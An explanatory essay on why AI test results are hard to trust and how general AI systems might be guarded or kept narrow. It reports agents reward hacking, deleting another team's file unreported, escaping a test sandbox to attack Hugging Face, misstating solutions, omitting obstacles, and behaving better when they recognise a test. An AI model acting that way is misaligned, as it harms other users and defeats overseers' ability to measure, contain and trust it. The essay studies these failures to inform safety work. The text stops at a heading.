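Even 97% accuracy is not much of a guarantee. If mistakes are independent, a model with that accuracy gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time, but it would finish a job with 100 such steps without a mistake only 5% of the time.

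Two models with the same average score can also behave very differently. Suppose one model always fails the same three questions in every 100, while another has a 3% chance of failing any question. Asking the second model three times and taking the majority answer would cut its error rate to about 0.3%. Asking the first model again would not help, though its users could learn which questions to avoid. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) looks for such differences by asking models each question from existing tests in at least five wordings, after checking that the wordings vary but mean the same thing.

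An average also depends on the mix of questions. In Kelly and colleagues' exam, 73% of the wrong answers came from questions about pictures, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less on these than on text questions. A company should expect a higher error rate than the average if it uses a model to read photographs, and a lower one if it uses the model only for text.

The researchers kept the exam's original question for each family only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also wanted failures that would look absurd to a person. The models' error rate is therefore probably lower on easy questions in general than on the exam. Because people can easily mark the answers, the exam also does not test what happens when a judge no longer notices the mistakes, as in the experiments with weaker judges.

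### How often agents cheat

Testers cannot observe honesty directly, so they often count cheating instead. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of 20 models working as agents on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), each agent goes through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and the testers run each variant five times. An agent cheats, which researchers call reward hacking, if it tampers with the program that scores it, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect.

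In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

Gray Swan calculates the share of runs in which the agent cheated and averages it over the 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
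| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Honesty did not simply decline with capability in this test. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the most capable publicly available models, and both are near the top of this table, among the models that cheated least. Opus 5.5 also cheated less than the older Opus 5. The developer seems to matter a great deal, since the seven models with the lowest cheating rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

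The exact figures are less certain than the broad pattern. Faisal reports that the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be nearly as high as the 8.0% measured for Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Other tests give quite different rates for the same model. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports on CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an unfinished test from Goodhart Labs.

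| Test | Cheating rate for Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|
| Gray Swan | 4.1% |
| CheatBench | 11% |
| Goodhart Labs | About 30% |

These figures can all be correct, because each test offers different ways to cheat. An agent that leaves the scoring program alone may still look up an answer it was supposed to work out. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, an earlier test of 13 models, the highest rate was only 13.9%. The ranking of models can also change from test to test. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tied in the Gray Swan test, but Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2 in the Goodhart Labs test.

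A cheating rate also counts every case equally, however serious. Deleting a colleague's file and attacking another company would each count once. Faisal recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) notes that several sources have seen the steps in exploits become more numerous and more complicated. Agents could therefore cheat less often while the remaining cases became more serious.

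Cheating rates have not fallen steadily with each new model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which METR, an organisation that tests AI models, detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. Later that year, GPT-6.2 Sol had one of the lowest rates in Gray Swan's tests. The two organisations' tests are too different to show how much OpenAI's models improved, but the results give no sign that cheating automatically rises or falls with capability.

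### What agents leave out of their reports

Cheating and dishonesty overlap but are different. An agent that deletes another team's file has overstepped its authority, even if it reports the deletion. It is also misleading if its report misrepresents what it did.

In the Goodhart Labs test, Fable 5.2 gave false descriptions of some of its solutions. When peralice skimmed the runs that the automatic grader had marked as cheating, the descriptions sounded legitimate and the grader seemed to be wrong. A closer look at the code showed that Fable 5.2 had stated slightly different numbers from those it had used, and the difference changed what the solution did.

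A report can also mislead by omission. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) compares the new models with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The new models did about as well as the earlier one on most of the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle to their work, such as a missing file. Suppose an agent has to compare this year's sales with last year's, can't find last year's file and uses an estimate instead. Every sentence in its report might be true, but a manager who isn't told about the missing file will trust the comparison too much.

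So a newer model can behave better on one measure of honesty and worse on another. OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. The omission rate therefore depends on the instructions as well as the model. Another company could build a product on the same model without those instructions and get more omissions.

### When a model recognises the test

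All these results depend on models behaving in tests as they would in use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say in the second *International AI Safety Report* that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed until after release.

A small experiment by peralice shows that the effect can be large. The researcher took a task on which Claude models often cheated and added one line at the start of the instructions, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave.

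| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line made little difference to the older model but cut the newer model's cheating by about four-fifths. The result is tentative, since it comes from a couple of days' work on one task and peralice chose the line because it had seemed the most revealing change in earlier experiments.

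If the pattern held more widely, it would distort comparisons over time. Suppose a model cheats in 34% of runs when it does not recognise a test and in 7% when it does. If it recognises half of all tests, testers will measure a cheating rate of 20.5%. If a new version recognises 90% of them, the measured rate will drop to 9.7%, even though the model cheats just as often as before when it does not recognise a test. This could explain part of the good record of recent models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the lowest cheating rate at Gray Swan, showed more signs of recognising that it was being evaluated.

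A model's written reasoning does not always show whether it has recognised a test. Højmark and colleagues describe Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was taking a grader into account in about 5% of sampled training runs. These signs appeared even where the instructions did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limits of its own assessment, the possibility that the company's models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

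Testers want to know how a model behaves outside tests. Good behaviour in a test that the model recognises may not tell them this, although recognising the test does no harm if the model would have behaved well anyway.

### Honest for the grader's sake

The experiments on training for approval showed how a model can learn to produce answers that only look good. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, asked whether training can also make a model pursue whatever it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automatic process that scores the model's work.

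In normal use, nobody can answer this by watching the model. If the grader rewards honesty and the developers want honesty, then a model that follows the developers and a model that follows the grader will both be honest. The researchers separated the two by changing what the model believed:

1. They wrote thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals, that describe a world in which the grader wants one thing and the developer's leadership wants the opposite.
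2. They wrote a matching set in which the two preferences are swapped.
3. They trained one copy of the model on each set. The documents say what the grader and the leadership prefer, but never show an AI system acting on it.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared what they did.

The difference between the copies measures how much the model's behaviour depends on the grader. The model is following its developers if both copies do what the leadership wants, and following the grader if both do what the grader wants.

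The researchers did not state the grader's preference in the instructions because a capable model might disbelieve the statement or treat it as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised the conflict as a test and sided with the user. The researchers needed the grader and the user to have opposite preferences because a model that learns only that the grader likes a certain style of code may reasonably conclude that users like it too.

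The researchers tested the method on three versions of an open OpenAI model. They had trained one to please a grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

They then tested copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that improved its abilities but included no safety training. In one task, the model has promised its supervisor to be honest and can finish the job only by breaking that promise.

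| Copy of o3 | Promises broken when the grader is said to reward finishing the task | Promises broken when the grader is said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy broke the promise in nearly 90% of runs before it saw any of the documents. Learning from them that the grader rewards honesty made it keep the promise most of the time, even though they also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A tester who saw only the 9% figure would think the model fairly honest, but its honesty would last only as long as it believed that the grader rewarded it.

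The same tendency appeared in harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more as training went on. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and the copies of o3 they used are not the version OpenAI released. The researchers have shown that this kind of training can make a model follow its grader, but not how strongly today's products do so.

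Developers may find it hard to train a model out of guessing what its grader will reward. They normally correct bad behaviour by adding training examples in which that behaviour loses reward. But a model that guesses correctly earns full reward on the new examples too, so they don't discourage the guessing.

Sifakis objects to studies that judge whether an AI system is ethical or responsible by its behaviour alone, because those qualities depend on why it acts. The o3 result supports the objection, since ordinary tests could not have distinguished the two kinds of honesty. However, the researchers partly overcame this problem by changing the model's beliefs and watching its behaviour, which revealed something about its reasons.

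### What a test result covers

Testing can support a statement such as "this version of the model, with these instructions, cheated in 0.8% of runs in these 25 scenarios". More runs of the same scenarios would make the figure more precise, but they would not show how often the model cheats in other kinds of scenario, and 25 is a small sample of the situations in which an agent could cheat. By the rule of three, a model that never cheated in 25 randomly chosen scenarios might still cheat in up to about 12% of others. Even that bound does not strictly apply here, because Gray Swan's scenarios are not a random sample of anyone's work.

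A model that does well on one kind of test does not necessarily do well on another. Gray Swan also tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that these attacks succeeded only 2.3% and 2.5% of the time against two of Google's Gemini 4 models, although Google's models did not have the best results on the cheating test.

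A low cheating rate can still add up to many failures. Gray Swan wants the rate to be very close to zero because agents face temptations to cheat many times a day, according to its report as quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. If each temptation carries an independent 0.8% risk, an agent that faces 100 of them has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once.

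Sifakis says safety-critical work requires a failure rate of about one in 100 million hours of operation, which he considers impossible to achieve with AI components at present. Confirming that rate by testing alone would require 10,000 vehicles to run day and night for more than three years without a failure.

Sifakis contrasts AI with traditional systems, which people trust because engineers can prove some of their properties and know their limits. Engineers often know the limits of narrow AI systems too, even when those systems learn from data. A car that only keeps to its lane has to handle a limited range of speeds, bends, road markings, light and weather. If engineers divide each of these five conditions into ten levels, they get 100,000 combinations, which a simulator can run through. They can also state what must always hold, such as the car staying between the lines, and have a program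 score every run. A car that also overtakes and crosses junctions has to deal with other drivers, so the number of combinations grows quickly.

Nobody can write such a list for a general assistant, whose users may ask about a tax form, a rash or a divorce.

A narrow system can fail even when the conditions it will face have been listed, as KataGo's losses to weak players showed. A general system can also be given a narrow job. If an insurer uses a general model only to copy dates from claim forms, it can estimate the error rate for that job by checking the model's answers on a random sample of its own forms against the correct dates. The estimate holds while the model, the instructions and the kind of form stay the same. It no longer covers the whole system if the insurer also lets customers ask the model whether their claims will succeed.

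## Can a general system be controlled without being fully verified?

An insurer that cannot predict how a general model will advise its customers can still deny the model access to payments and switch it off when something goes wrong. This kind of control may require much less knowledge than verifying everything the model could do. But Yampolskiy (2022) argues in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* that people cannot both fully control very advanced AI and be safe. Other researchers aim for partial control with a stated guarantee, which they hope to get by verifying something simpler than the model.

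### Four ways to obey an order to stop

Yampolskiy imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. He distinguishes four kinds of control by what the car does next.

| Kind of control | What the car does | What the passenger gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway | Safety, because the car carries out dangerous orders literally |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, such as the hard shoulder | The choice of exactly when and where to stop |
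| Aligned | Pulls in at the next rest stop, on the guess that the passenger needs a toilet | The literal order, because the car acts on a guess about what the passenger wants |
| Delegated | Stops at a gym without any order, because it predicts that a workout would do the passenger good | The decision itself |

Under explicit control, the danger comes from people, whose orders may be mistaken, contradictory or malicious. Under delegated control, he thinks people lose safety as well as control. He argues that an adviser that shared our values would be of little use, and one with different values would have to impose them on people or change people until they agreed. The two kinds of control in between trade some safety for some control and guarantee neither.

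The argument about advisers conflates values with knowledge. A doctor can want exactly what her patient wants and still be useful, because she knows more about medicine. The trade-off between safety and control is a more convincing concern, but designers can choose a different balance for different commands. A car could pull over at the first safe place when a passenger asks it to stop, and also have a red button that applies the brakes immediately.

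For explicit control, Yampolskiy offers a proof modelled on the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"). If a system is ordered to disobey, it can follow the order only by disobeying it, but then it has not followed the order. Therefore, no system can obey every possible order.

No system can obey the order "disobey", so perfect obedience is impossible, but a soldier could not follow that order either. The paradox has little bearing on whether people can stop a system or confine it to safe actions, because those depend on what the system does, whatever it has been told. Suppose a carmaker guarantees that its car never exceeds 30 kilometres an hour and stops within five seconds of someone pressing the red button. If a passenger says "disobey", the car may drive on, turn left or do nothing without breaking either guarantee. The carmaker could also avoid the paradox by making the car accept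 only a fixed list of commands, none of which mentions obedience.

Yampolskiy also quotes an argument from control theory that regulators that work by measuring an error can never be perfect, because a regulator that removed every error would have nothing left to measure. A thermostat, for example, never holds a room at exactly 20 degrees, but it keeps the room comfortable.

His conclusion is about completely controlling, with 100% certainty, a superintelligent system that keeps improving itself. He chose that case because it is the hardest, and he thinks partial safety is not enough when humanity's existence is at stake. He accepts that people can fully control a tic-tac-toe program. He also accepts that they could trade some of a system's capability for some control over it, and that the result might be very beneficial with only limited risk. This leaves open how much control people can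 have over a general system and how strongly they can guarantee it.

### Guards around a component nobody trusts

Bloomfield and Rushby describe two approaches to making a system with an AI component safe. In what they call the trustworthiness perspective, developers try to gain confidence in the AI itself through careful training, testing and built-in safeguards. In the dependability perspective, engineers assume that the AI may do anything and rely on simpler components around it that they can check. Most practical designs combine the two, but Bloomfield and Rushby emphasize the second.

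An example from the safety engineer Phil Koopman shows why finding and fixing faults may not make an AI component safe. In it, two systems each fail dangerously about once in a million uses.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hidden faults | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each fault causes a failure | Once in 100 million uses | Once in 100 billion uses |
| Faults found after a billion uses | Nearly all | About 1% |

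If the developers repair every fault they find, system A becomes very safe, but system B remains almost as dangerous as before, even after about a thousand repairs. Bloomfield and Rushby expect general models to behave more like system B, with minor failures becoming rarer while serious ones stay almost as common.

A guard avoids this problem if it works no matter which fault occurs. In one of their examples, an AI system flies an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed area. A conventional navigation system tracks the aircraft's position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the aircraft gets too close to the edge.

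Suppose the aircraft flies at no more than 50 metres per second and can bank at 30 degrees. Its turning radius is then about 440 metres, from the formula *v*²/(*g* tan 30°), where *v* is the speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. If the aircraft is heading straight for a long, straight boundary, it will travel another 440 metres towards it before flying parallel to it. The guard may take three seconds to react and start the turn, which adds 150 metres, and the navigation system may be wrong by 10 metres, for a total of 600 metres. If the guard takes over 650 metres from the boundary, the aircraft stays inside, and the fallback program can then fly it back to the middle of the area and circle until an operator takes charge.

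The calculation does not depend on the AI system, so its developers could retrain it every night, or replace it with a general model, without redoing the proof. However, the proof assumes that the air is still, that the navigation error never exceeds 10 metres, and that the guard's commands always override the AI's. It also covers only one hazard. The aircraft could still hit another aircraft inside the area or fail to do its job.

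The guard can be this simple because position is easy to measure. A self-driving car's guard needs the positions of pedestrians, and engineers usually need machine learning to find them in camera images. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking with a bicycle. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same software would have checked the car's decisions using the same wrong classifications and predictions.

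Automatic emergency braking avoids most of this difficulty because its task is narrow. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that it can work with a simple sensor such as radar and the equations for how a car brakes, so engineers can strongly assure it for a limited case such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. It does not prevent most other kinds of accident, and it can brake hard unnecessarily and cause a rear-end collision.

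They suggest a middle layer to make such interventions rarer. For example, the main system might classify an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it, and the emergency system would slam on the brakes at the last moment. The middle layer, a second AI system that registers only "possible obstacle", could have changed lanes earlier. Nobody has to prove that this layer is safe, because the emergency brake is still there if it fails.

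A second AI system cannot replace a guard that engineers can verify. If two systems each miss one pedestrian in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in 100 million cases. But some scenes are hard for any system to interpret, and Bloomfield and Rushby know of no feasible way to show that two systems will not fail on the same ones. Sometimes it is easier to change the job, for example by running a driverless shuttle bus on its own fenced track, where it doesn't need to recognise pedestrians.

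### Why an agent on the internet is harder to guard

The aircraft's guard needs only a few numbers, such as position, height and speed, and engineers can specify which combinations are unsafe. An agent with a computer and an internet connection can write any message, command or program, and the same action may be harmless or harmful depending on the circumstances. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a user asking a language model to rewrite a text. The user may be improving their English or disguising plagiarism, and a guard that checks only the text cannot distinguish between the two.

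The agent in Gray Swan's tests that deleted another team's file raises the same problem. The deletion was wrong only because someone still needed the file, and a guard would have needed that information to recognize the mistake. Harm can also come from a series of actions that each look innocent, such as renting a server, copying a customer list to it and sending the server's address to a competitor. Rice's theorem also means that no guard can correctly classify every program an agent might write, although a guard can reject any program it fails to clear.

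The difficulty of controlling a system comes from the range of actions it can take rather than from the generality of its model. Suppose a grower connects a large language model to a greenhouse heater and adds a controller that keeps the temperature between 15 and 25 degrees whatever the model outputs. The model is still general, but the controller needs only a thermometer, a heater switch and a vent. If the grower also lets the model order supplies and email customers, the controller still protects the plants but does not limit the orders or emails.

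The guard also does not ensure that the model is honest. The model could give the grower a false reason for every temperature it requests, and the greenhouse would still stay within its limits. If the grower acts on what the model says about pests or prices, the model also affects the world through the grower, whose actions no controller restricts.

Developers can limit what an agent can do by giving it only a few folders to work in and cutting it off from the internet. "Nothing leaves this environment" is a much simpler specification than "do no harm", but someone still has to enforce it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from this kind of environment during a cybersecurity test.

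In this incident, one of the leading developers failed to contain its own agents during a test in which it had every reason to expect hacking attempts. Containment may still be possible, since a better-built environment might have held. Estimates of how often a barrier fails in ordinary use are of little help, because an agent that is good at finding security flaws can search for one that gets it past the barrier, much as the adversary searched for a weakness in KataGo. The barrier therefore needs a proof that it will hold, or at least much stronger evidence than a record of having worked so far.

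### Proofs that include a model of the world

A fence around an aircraft does not require anyone to predict what the aircraft will do to the economy. For many of the jobs people want to give a general system, the harm would appear later and somewhere else, so a guard has to predict consequences. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a design in which a proof covers those consequences. It has three parts:

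- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world, including how uncertain those effects are.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier is a program that proves that the system or its output meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the chance that it does not.

Nothing the AI produces takes effect until the verifier approves it, so the AI can remain a black box. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had already argued in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the best tool people have for controlling a more intelligent system. However capable the system is, it cannot prove something false, and a reliable program can check its proofs with little computation. Mathematicians accepted Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 because several independent programs had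 checked it.

Tegmark and Omohundro would build the checks into hardware. Chips would run only programs that came with a proof of safety, and drones would not take off without one. They also expect the finished programs to be mostly ordinary code, because large neural networks are so hard to verify. AI would discover a useful method and write it as a program, with a proof that the program meets its specification.

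The verifier's job is similar to what Lean does for mathematics, and AI is making such proofs much easier to write. The other two parts are harder, as three of Dalrymple and colleagues' suggested applications show.

| Application | What the specification has to cover | What the world model has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a program into another language | The new program does the same as the old one and lacks certain security flaws | The permitted inputs and what an attacker can do |
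| Driving a car | A ranked set of driving rules, with a smaller set for unexpected situations | The car, the road, the weather, other road users and what people want |
| Diagnosing illness | A correct diagnosis and an effective treatment | The human body and the environmental causes of disease |

Programmers can write much of the first row today. Nobody has a model of the human body good enough for the last row, and a proof based on a poor model would not protect a patient.

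The specification can fail even if the world model is accurate. Harm has no agreed definition, so a developer might substitute something measurable, such as the number of patients who return to hospital within a month. This may track harm well until an AI system starts to optimise it, for instance by recommending treatments whose side effects take six weeks to appear. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a specification has to be very accurate to hold up against a system that plans well. They also considered requiring an AI never to give advice it believes to be harmful, but verifying this would require a reliable way to read its beliefs.

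Even a simple specification can leave out what people care about. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, but a computer that meets this specification would still let in a thief who had talked an employee into revealing a password.

### The replies to the critics

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by saying that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by the right amount. Suppose that the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, and that the verifier has proved a plan of *n* steps safe according to the model. The plan is then safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. To guarantee 99.9% over 1,000 steps,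 the model could be wrong at most about once in a million steps. Applying the formula requires knowing ε, which nobody does for models of human society.

One proposal for handling human behaviour is a world model that lists everything a person might do, rather than predicting what they will do. The verifier then has to show that the plan is safe in every case. If a pedestrian might run in any direction at three metres per second and a car needs two seconds to stop, the verifier assumes she could reach any spot within six metres. This gives a guarantee, though the car may hardly move on a crowded street. The method works less well for advice, because a reader might do almost anything in response, and a verifier that had to allow for every response would reject nearly all advice.

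They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, accurate models of the world must be possible. That may be true, but people may not be able to read and check an accurate model inside an AI system, and they expect a trade-off between accuracy and readability in some cases. A proof of safety also has to cover every way things could go wrong, whereas a plan to do damage has to work in only one way.

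The weakest of the objections comes from Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher quoted in *On Controllability of AI*, who doubted that a proof of safety would still hold after the next revision of physics. Today's physics is extremely accurate under ordinary conditions, and Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the specification require the system to stay within them. They concede that physics alone is not enough to determine whether a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

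Their broadest reply is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can dispute them. This is an advantage over testing, but some designs need far fewer assumptions than others. The proof about the aircraft's fence needs only a few, and engineers can check each one with instruments.

The design also has a safeguard against errors in the world model. While the system runs, a monitor compares what happens with what the model predicted. If the two diverge, a backup system takes over and brings the machine to a safe state, much like the aircraft's fallback program. People can also approve the system for a short period at a time, which leaves less for the proof to cover. Both measures help most when errors show up early and the machine can reach a safe state, as a car can by pulling over. They help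 less when an action can't be undone, such as sending a message that thousands of people have already read.

In 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby called proposals for guaranteed safe AI "speculative".

### What became of the British programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this design since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led at first. ARIA set out to show that leading AI models could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checked its outputs.

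The programme has since changed course. According to ARIA's interview with Dalrymple, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the agency was about to choose a team to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper when it stopped the competition. General models had improved so quickly that Dalrymple expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. Ammann published a revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, as programme director in May 2026. She reports that ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the specialised AI into tools for modelling and proof, and she judges that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. Dalrymple is now a technical adviser, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

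The programme is due to end in late 2027, and its first priority is now cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a firewall with a proof of correctness, which could protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. It would make it harder for an AI agent to break into those systems, but software is the field where specifications and world models are easiest to write. Faster progress in AI has helped with proofs, and Ammann expects that what people must still take on trust will mostly be the specifications and assumptions, which they will have to check carefully.

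### A guard that predicts but does not act

If people cannot write the world model, they might train an AI system to learn one. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who also worked on the guaranteed-safe design, proposes a system of this kind called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) presents it as an alternative to the general-purpose agents that leading companies are building. Scientist AI would explain the world and answer questions, but would not pursue goals or act. Researchers could use it to speed up science, and developers could use it as a guard on agents that other people build.

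Scientist AI would have two main parts, one that generates theories to explain the available data and another that uses those theories to answer questions. The method for learning theories goes back to earlier work by Bengio that Dalrymple and colleagues summarise. It relies on Bayes' rule, by which the probability of a theory *T* given the data *D* is proportional to how plausible *T* was beforehand multiplied by how well it predicts *D*:

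*P*(*T* | *D*) ∝ *P*(*T*) × *P*(*D* | *T*)

Nobody can calculate the probability of every possible theory, so a neural network learns to produce theories roughly in proportion to their probability. With more computing power, its output should get closer to the correct proportions. The system would keep considering many theories, which should make it less likely to be confidently wrong in a new situation than a system that commits to one.

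Suppose an agent wants to change the settings of a water treatment plant, and two theories about the plant fit its records. One is 90% likely to be true and implies a 0.1% chance that the change will contaminate the water. The other is 10% likely to be true and implies a 30% chance. If the risk limit were 1%, a guard that used only the likelier theory would estimate the risk at 0.1% and allow the change. A guard that used both would estimate it at 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 3.1%, and block the change.

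Such a guard could judge a much wider range of actions than a fence can. If training rewards it only for explaining data, it would also lack the incentive that led models trained on human approval to become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

However, the calculation is only as accurate as the theories in it. If the network never produces the theory that predicts contamination, the guard will wrongly report a low risk. Even if the proportions would become correct with enough computing, an operator cannot tell from this how far off they are today. By Bloomfield and Rushby's standards, Scientist AI would therefore be an unassured guard. It could still be useful as a middle layer, especially if it failed on different cases from the agent it was checking, but it could not replace a shutdown system that engineers have verified.

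Someone also has to decide what the guard should predict. Contamination of a water supply has a chemical definition, but "harm" in general does not, so the specification problem remains. Running the guard in the kind of loop that Tallinn described to Karnofsky would also turn it into an agent with goals.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a research plan and does not report tests of a working system. Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. The most informative test would be to train such a system without any examples of a particular kind of accident, then check whether it gives that accident a realistic probability before one happens.

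## Would powerful AI stay narrow, and what would that cost?

Some researchers propose that nobody build the most dangerous general systems, rather than relying on guards and containment. People would get the benefits of AI from systems that are easier to check. This works only if the easier-to-check systems are useful enough and their developers do not gradually make them more general and autonomous.

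### Three proposals

Aguirre wants governments to stop anyone from building a system that combines high autonomy, high generality and superhuman capability. Companies would have to report how much computation they use, and both the law and security features in AI chips would cap it. A developer who combined all three properties anyway would be strictly liable, so victims could claim damages without proving negligence. The caps would still allow many specialised systems. AlphaFold's training took about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4's, according to figures in Keep The Future Human.

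The Tool AI Pathway, which the Foresight Institute published in 2025, describes a future in which developers scale up powerful AI that assists people and has limited agency. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers interviewed experts and then wrote the scenario, which looks ahead to 2035. Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* presents it as a starting point for criticism, not a prediction. Nearly all the experts preferred such a future, at least in the near term. This surprised one reader, because only one of 39 people in his own poll had supported banning AI agents. A project member replied that the experts mostly saw tool AI as an interim stage, which would leave people free to develop AGI later.

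Yampolskiy argued for narrow tools at a conference in Seoul in September 2026 (Viet Nam News, 2026). He said that a narrow system usually fails within its own task, while a general agent can fail in many more ways. He thinks narrow tools could bring much of AI's financial and scientific benefit, and gave protein folding as an example.

| Proposal | What people would not build | What they could still build | For how long |
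|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Systems high in autonomy, generality and capability together | Superhuman narrow systems, general oracles, general systems at human level | Until science and government are ready |
| Tool AI Pathway | Powerful AI that acts on its own | Advanced systems that assist people | Mostly as an interim stage |
| Yampolskiy | Superintelligence | Narrow tools, with as little regulation as possible if they harm nobody else | Until someone knows how to control superintelligence |

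Only Yampolskiy asks for strictly narrow AI. Aguirre would allow a very general system that only answers questions, and the Pathway limits autonomy more than scope.

### The person as the slowest step

Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose to agents for two reasons. One is economic. Suppose a trading decision takes two seconds, one for the program's calculation and one for a person's approval. However fast the program becomes, the decision still takes at least a second, so the firm can at most double its speed. This is a case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If the person takes a share *h* of the original time and the machine becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes

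1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

times faster, which never exceeds 1/*h*.

The temptation to remove the person who approves a program's decisions grows as the program improves. If the program and the person each take one second, removing the person would cut the decision time from two seconds to one. Once the program is ten times faster, removing the person would cut the time from 1.1 seconds to 0.1, making the process 11 times faster. Gwern thinks no high-frequency trading firm can keep many people in the loop and stay profitable, which makes it hard for anyone to find a fault before the losses mount, as happened at the trading firm Knight Capital.

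The person may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", each player uses a chess program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players let the program suggest moves and chose among them. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now mostly help by preparing openings. This also happened in the experiments where people lowered an AI system's accuracy by overruling it on a task it did better than they did.

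Gwern adds that people want results, and advice is only a substitute. For example, a traveller would rather arrive without driving than be given a good route to drive.

How much human approval slows work down depends on the job. If a drug trial lasts 100 days and its approval takes one day, removing the approval saves about 1% of the time. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) accepts that the need to react quickly can push people to hand over tactical control to AI systems in markets and on battlefields. He expects much less pressure to hand over strategic decisions, where the stakes are higher, speed matters less and people can evaluate the advice. The last reason is the weakest, because people often cannot tell good strategic advice from bad when it comes from a more capable system.

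### Learning by acting

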